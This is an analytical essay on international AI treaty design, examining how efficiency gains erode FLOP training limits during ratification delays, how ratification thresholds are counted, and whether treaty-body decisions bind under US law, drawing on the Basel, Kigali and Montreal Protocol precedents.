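### A tenfold cut that waits for ratification

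Suppose the parties to an AI treaty decide that models trained with 10^24 FLOP have become too dangerous, and they adopt an amendment that lowers the limit to 10^23. The amendment then has to wait for ratification. If c is the size of the cut and g is the yearly gain in efficiency, the waiting time that cancels the cut is:

t = ln c / ln g

If an amendment cuts the training limit tenfold, from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, and training efficiency triples each year, the efficiency gain cancels the cut in 2.1 years. A developer can then use 10^23 FLOP to train a model that needed 10^24 FLOP when the amendment was adopted. If the amendment enters into force at that point, the new limit will already allow the models that the parties wanted to stop.

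| Estimate | Gain per year | Range given | Wait that cancels a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1 to 50 | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 | 1 year |
| MIRI, catching up, median | 16 | | 10 months |
| MIRI, catching up, forecast | 20 | 2 to 200 | 9 months |
| MIRI, catching up, weighted mean | 60 | | 7 months |

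The late cut would still do some good, since developers could otherwise use ten times as much computation. By the time the cut took effect, a run at the old limit would be equivalent to a 10^25 FLOP run using the methods available when the amendment was adopted. But the cut would only limit capability to the level that had alarmed the parties, and during the wait developers could legally have gone well beyond it.

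Two years would be a short wait for a treaty amendment. The Kigali Amendment, which needed only twenty ratifications, took 2.2 years to enter into force, and the Doha Amendment took eight. If efficiency tripled every year for eight years, the computation needed to train a given model would fall more than 6,500-fold, though nobody knows whether the trend would last that long.

The parties could allow for the delay by adopting a lower limit than they want. If they expect to wait two years, with a threefold gain each year, they would write about 10^22 FLOP to get the effect of 10^23. But they would need to know the rate, and the range that Ho and colleagues give implies a correction over two years of anywhere from none to 2,500-fold. A limit set far too low would stop a lot of harmless work, and governments might refuse to ratify it for that reason.

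### Whether progress would slow under a limit

All these estimates come from years in which developers were using more and more computation, and some of the gains may depend on that growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments that tested old and new methods at several sizes of training run. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of new methods might reduce the computation needed by only a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware over the same time. An earlier estimate for the field as a whole was a 22,000-fold reduction. Most of the measured gain came from the move to the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run.

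If this is right, a limit that keeps runs small would also slow efficiency gains. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency improves 2.23 times a year for runs of about 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, the gains would offset a tenfold cut in training computation after 2.9 years. But the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so this estimate extrapolates by five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out post-training and did not test better data. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved in the past year without much growth in training computation, which better data explains more easily than the effect of scale does.

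A ban on research into better methods would slow the gains further. The draft treaty includes such a ban and also requires training runs above 10^22 FLOP to use only techniques from an approved list. If the ban reduced the yearly gain from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, the gains would take 5.7 years to cancel a tenfold cut. Scher and colleagues think the ban is enforceable partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. The ban would already bind the parties while a later amendment awaited ratification, but it would not protect the original treaty during its own wait.

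Even an effective ban might miss an occasional large discovery. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. One secret advance of that size would offset most of a tenfold cut in the training limit.

Cheaper chips let more people reach a FLOP limit, although the limit stays at the same number of operations. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, this makes a given model almost four times cheaper to train each year. A model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor smaller groups of chips every year, or monitor small groups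 from the start. Automated AI research could speed up these changes.

### Delay when the parties want a higher limit

Waiting for ratification delays increases in the limit as well as cuts. Suppose researchers find reliable ways to make AI systems safe, and the parties adopt an amendment that raises the limit from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. Developers must stay at 10^24 until it enters into force. But if training efficiency triples each year, then after 2.1 years they can use 10^24 FLOP to train a model that would have needed 10^25 at adoption, even if no government has ratified the amendment.

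Governments that want a looser limit therefore get much of what they asked for while ratification is delayed, and those that want a tighter one lose what they asked for. The difference would shrink if a research ban kept training efficiency from improving.

Slow increases also have an advantage, because a mistaken increase is hard to undo. Once a developer has trained a model and published its weights (the numbers that make it work), governments can't realistically stop people from using it, as Scher and colleagues concede about models that already exist. If a limit is too low, governments can raise it later, though medicines or other benefits will have been delayed. People who expect large benefits from AI and doubt the danger will find that delay unacceptable. Anyone who takes the danger seriously has good reason to support using ratification for increases and a faster process for cuts.

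### Different limits in different countries

An amendment normally binds only the parties that ratify it. After the cut in the example entered into force, developers in countries that had ratified could use only 10^23 FLOP, while those in other member countries could still use 10^24. A government that ratified would therefore put its own companies at a disadvantage. The Ban Amendment gave listed countries a similar reason not to ratify, but they stood to lose a share of the waste trade, whereas a government ratifying an AI limit might think it was giving up a military lead.

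AI training is also easier to move than a shipment of batteries. Companies already rent chips remotely, so a developer in a country with the lower limit could do its training runs in a country with the higher one without moving its staff. The draft treaty requires each party to stop such runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction". This would probably cover a domestic company that rents chips abroad, but might not cover a foreign subsidiary.

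Developers would also have a reason to hurry. Under Basel's rule, the new limit would take effect ninety days after the last necessary ratification, so everyone would know the date in advance. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed, 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, so a company with that many chips could train more than seventy models at the old limit during the ninety days. Developers would have had an even earlier warning when the amendment was adopted, years before.

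The draft treaty discourages some of this. It allows no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on any model that existed before the treaty entered into force. But the owner could still use the model, and rivals could not legally build another like it. The parties could remove more of the reward with an earlier cut-off, for example by banning the use of any model above the new limit whose training began after the adoption date. That would work for models that companies keep on their own computers, but not for those whose weights they had published.

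No country has yet been subject to a treaty limit on AI training, so these predictions are based on incentives. How far companies went would depend on how much they expected to gain from one large training run.

### Counting states when few of them have the chips

Suppose the 40 parties to an AI treaty adopt an amendment, and 80 more states join before it enters into force. The amendment needs ratification by three-fourths of the parties, but the treaty doesn't specify which parties to count. At adoption, the current-time and fixed-time approaches both require 30 ratifications. Once there are 120 parties, the current-time approach requires 90 from any of them, while the fixed-time approach still requires 30 from the original 40. The mixed approach, which the Aarhus parties considered, requires 30 from any party.

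| Original parties that ratify | Later parties that ratify | Total | Current-time approach | Fixed-time approach | Mixed approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 70 | 99 | in force | not in force | in force |
| 30 | 10 | 40 | not in force | in force | in force |
| 0 | 30 | 30 | not in force | not in force | in force |

In the first row, 99 of 120 parties have ratified, but under the fixed-time approach the amendment is still one original party's ratification short of entering into force. In the second, ratification by a third of the parties is enough under the same approach. The Basel parties could argue about such results for years because their ban was not yet in force. Under an AI treaty, governments might disagree about whether a training run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP was legal at the time. This doubt could be dangerous, since the draft lets parties use force in some circumstances against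 a country that is trying to build superintelligence.

None of the three approaches takes account of who has the chips. In the second row, if the United States and China are among the ten original parties that did not ratify, the amendment still enters into force under the fixed-time approach but restrains almost nobody who could exceed the limit. Conversely, eleven original parties without large data centres could block a cut that both powers had ratified, and under the current-time approach any 31 parties could do so. Most of them would probably not oppose the cut, but they would be slow to ratify because doing so would change nothing at home, which is also what held up the Ban Amendment.

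### What better drafting could fix

The easiest fix is to specify which parties count toward the ratification threshold. A phrase such as "three-fourths of the States that were Parties on the date of adoption" would have prevented the Basel dispute. Negotiators give up nothing by agreeing to this at the start, when no government knows which approach will suit it later. But it would not have brought the Ban Amendment into force any sooner, so an AI treaty would need more than clearer wording.

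A clause could also require ratification by particular states. If it named the United States and China, no cut could enter into force without binding the two main developers, and neither would have to accept a lower limit before the other. But either could block the cut for everyone. The choice of states would also be based on today's distribution of chips, and another country might matter more in ten years.

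A ratification threshold based on shares of the world's AI chips would adjust to such changes, much as the Paris Agreement's threshold used shares of emissions. The draft treaty would make this possible for amendments because it requires a register of chips. Each party must register every group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s within 120 days of entry into force, and update the register at least every 90 days. Negotiators could then require ratification by parties with, say, 80% of the registered chips. They would have to specify which edition of the register to use to avoid repeating the omission in Article 17. The treaty's own entry into force could not depend on such a share, because the register would not exist yet.

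Deadlines are harder to judge because their effect depends on what happens when they pass. If an amendment lapses after two years without enough ratifications, supporters have a reason to hurry, but opponents can block it by waiting. If it takes effect at the deadline for every party that has not objected, the deadline becomes an opt-out procedure. With Basel's six-month objection period, a threefold yearly gain would weaken a cut by a factor of 1.7 before it applied, and a sixfold gain by a factor of 2.4. A tenfold cut would keep a good part of its effect in either case.

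Provisional application could bring the main developers under a lower limit at once, if their governments agreed to apply the amendment before it entered into force. It suits a training limit better than it would have suited the waste ban, because two governments could cover most of the training that matters. But a state can normally end provisional application by giving notice that it doesn't intend to become a party, and a government may lack the power to restrain private companies until its legislature has acted.

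The remaining option is to put the number in an annex that the parties can change without ratification. Scher and colleagues suggest that a real treaty would probably leave such details to later documents. The main text would have to authorise the annex clearly, because the Basel parties could not use their quick procedure for Annex VII. Parties that objected would not be bound by the new limit, unless the treaty denied them the right to opt out, as the draft does.

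The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals is a precedent for changing limits without ratification. Its parties can make "adjustments" without formally amending the treaty. In 1997 they used one to require developed countries to stop producing and consuming methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005. Congress had written such adjustments into American law in advance by defining the Protocol to include them. The D.C. Circuit described this history in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), a case about methyl bromide that also shows the limits of changing a treaty without ratification.

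### Consent and domestic law

The Protocol banned methyl bromide after 2004 except for "critical uses" that the parties agreed to allow. In March 2004 they allowed the United States 8,942 metric tons for 2005, of which up to 7,659 could be new production and the rest had to come from existing stocks. They also decided that governments were to permit new production only when stocks were insufficient. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then authorised the full 7,659 tons without subtracting the stocks, which seemed at least as large as the whole allowance. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that the agency had violated the parties' decisions and therefore the American law that required it to respect the Protocol.

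The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the claim on 29 August 2006. Judge Raymond Randolph wrote that the parties' decisions were "not 'law'" under the statute and that federal courts could not enforce them. If they were law, Congress would have handed lawmaking to an international body, or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. To avoid this constitutional problem, the court treated the decisions as political commitments that governments enforce through negotiation. Randolph wrote that if the members of a treaty to save fuel later agreed at a meeting on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think they had changed American law.

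The constitutional argument attracted the most attention, according to *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on the legal blog Opinio Juris. But the court did not need to settle it, and a law journal summary, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017), describes the court's remarks on it as dicta, which do not bind later courts. Judge Harry Edwards, who agreed with the result, called the holding "precise and limited". He stressed that the decisions only filled gaps in the Protocol and did not explain any unclear words in it.

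The Basel parties' 2011 decision clarified an unclear phrase, and Edwards's opinion leaves room for a court to consider such a decision when it interprets a treaty. Changing a FLOP limit would not clarify anything unclear. If the United States joined an AI treaty with a limit of 10^24 FLOP and a meeting of the parties lowered it to 10^23, an American company that trained a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would probably have broken no law that a court could enforce, unless Congress had provided for the change. The United States might still be in breach of its obligations to other countries.

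A campaign group that wanted a court to enforce the lower limit would also have to show that its members were likely to suffer harm. The environmental group could do so because scientists had calculated the risk, and the judges inferred that two to four of its nearly half a million members would develop cancer as a result of the rule. Nobody has a comparable calculation of the harm from one additional AI model.

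Ratification deals with these problems because it involves the institutions that can make a limit enforceable. A training limit needs inspectors with a right of entry, penalties for companies, and perhaps compensation for owners whose chips the government takes over. In the United States, only Congress can provide most of this. In 1998 it passed a separate law to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to private industry. A limit that skips the legislature may take legal effect sooner but restrain nobody. Ratification also has a democratic justification, since a limit could close down part of a country's industry, and voters can hold their own parliament responsible for that but not a council of two foreign governments.

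These are strong reasons for a legislature to approve the treaty, but weaker reasons to make it approve every new limit. When Congress approves the treaty, it could authorise a range, for example any limit between 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP that the parties agree on. American officials could then enforce a cut within that range as soon as the parties adopted it, and would need new consent only to go outside it. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission change its threshold in roughly this way.

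The pesticide case leaves some doubt about whether American courts would accept such a range. Both sides agreed that the disputed decisions were not adjustments, so the court never ruled on the easier adjustment procedure. Congress has also been cautious with that procedure. When it applied the 1997 adjustment, it told the EPA to follow a schedule no stricter than the one in effect on 21 October 1998, so a later tightening by the parties would not have applied automatically.

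Even if courts accepted the range, it would run out. It allows a hundredfold cut in the limit, from 10^24 to 10^22. If the parties lowered the limit just fast enough to match gains in efficiency, the range would last 4.2 years at a threefold yearly gain, 2.6 years at sixfold and 1.5 years at twentyfold. Congress would then have to vote again, as would any other legislature that had set the same bounds.
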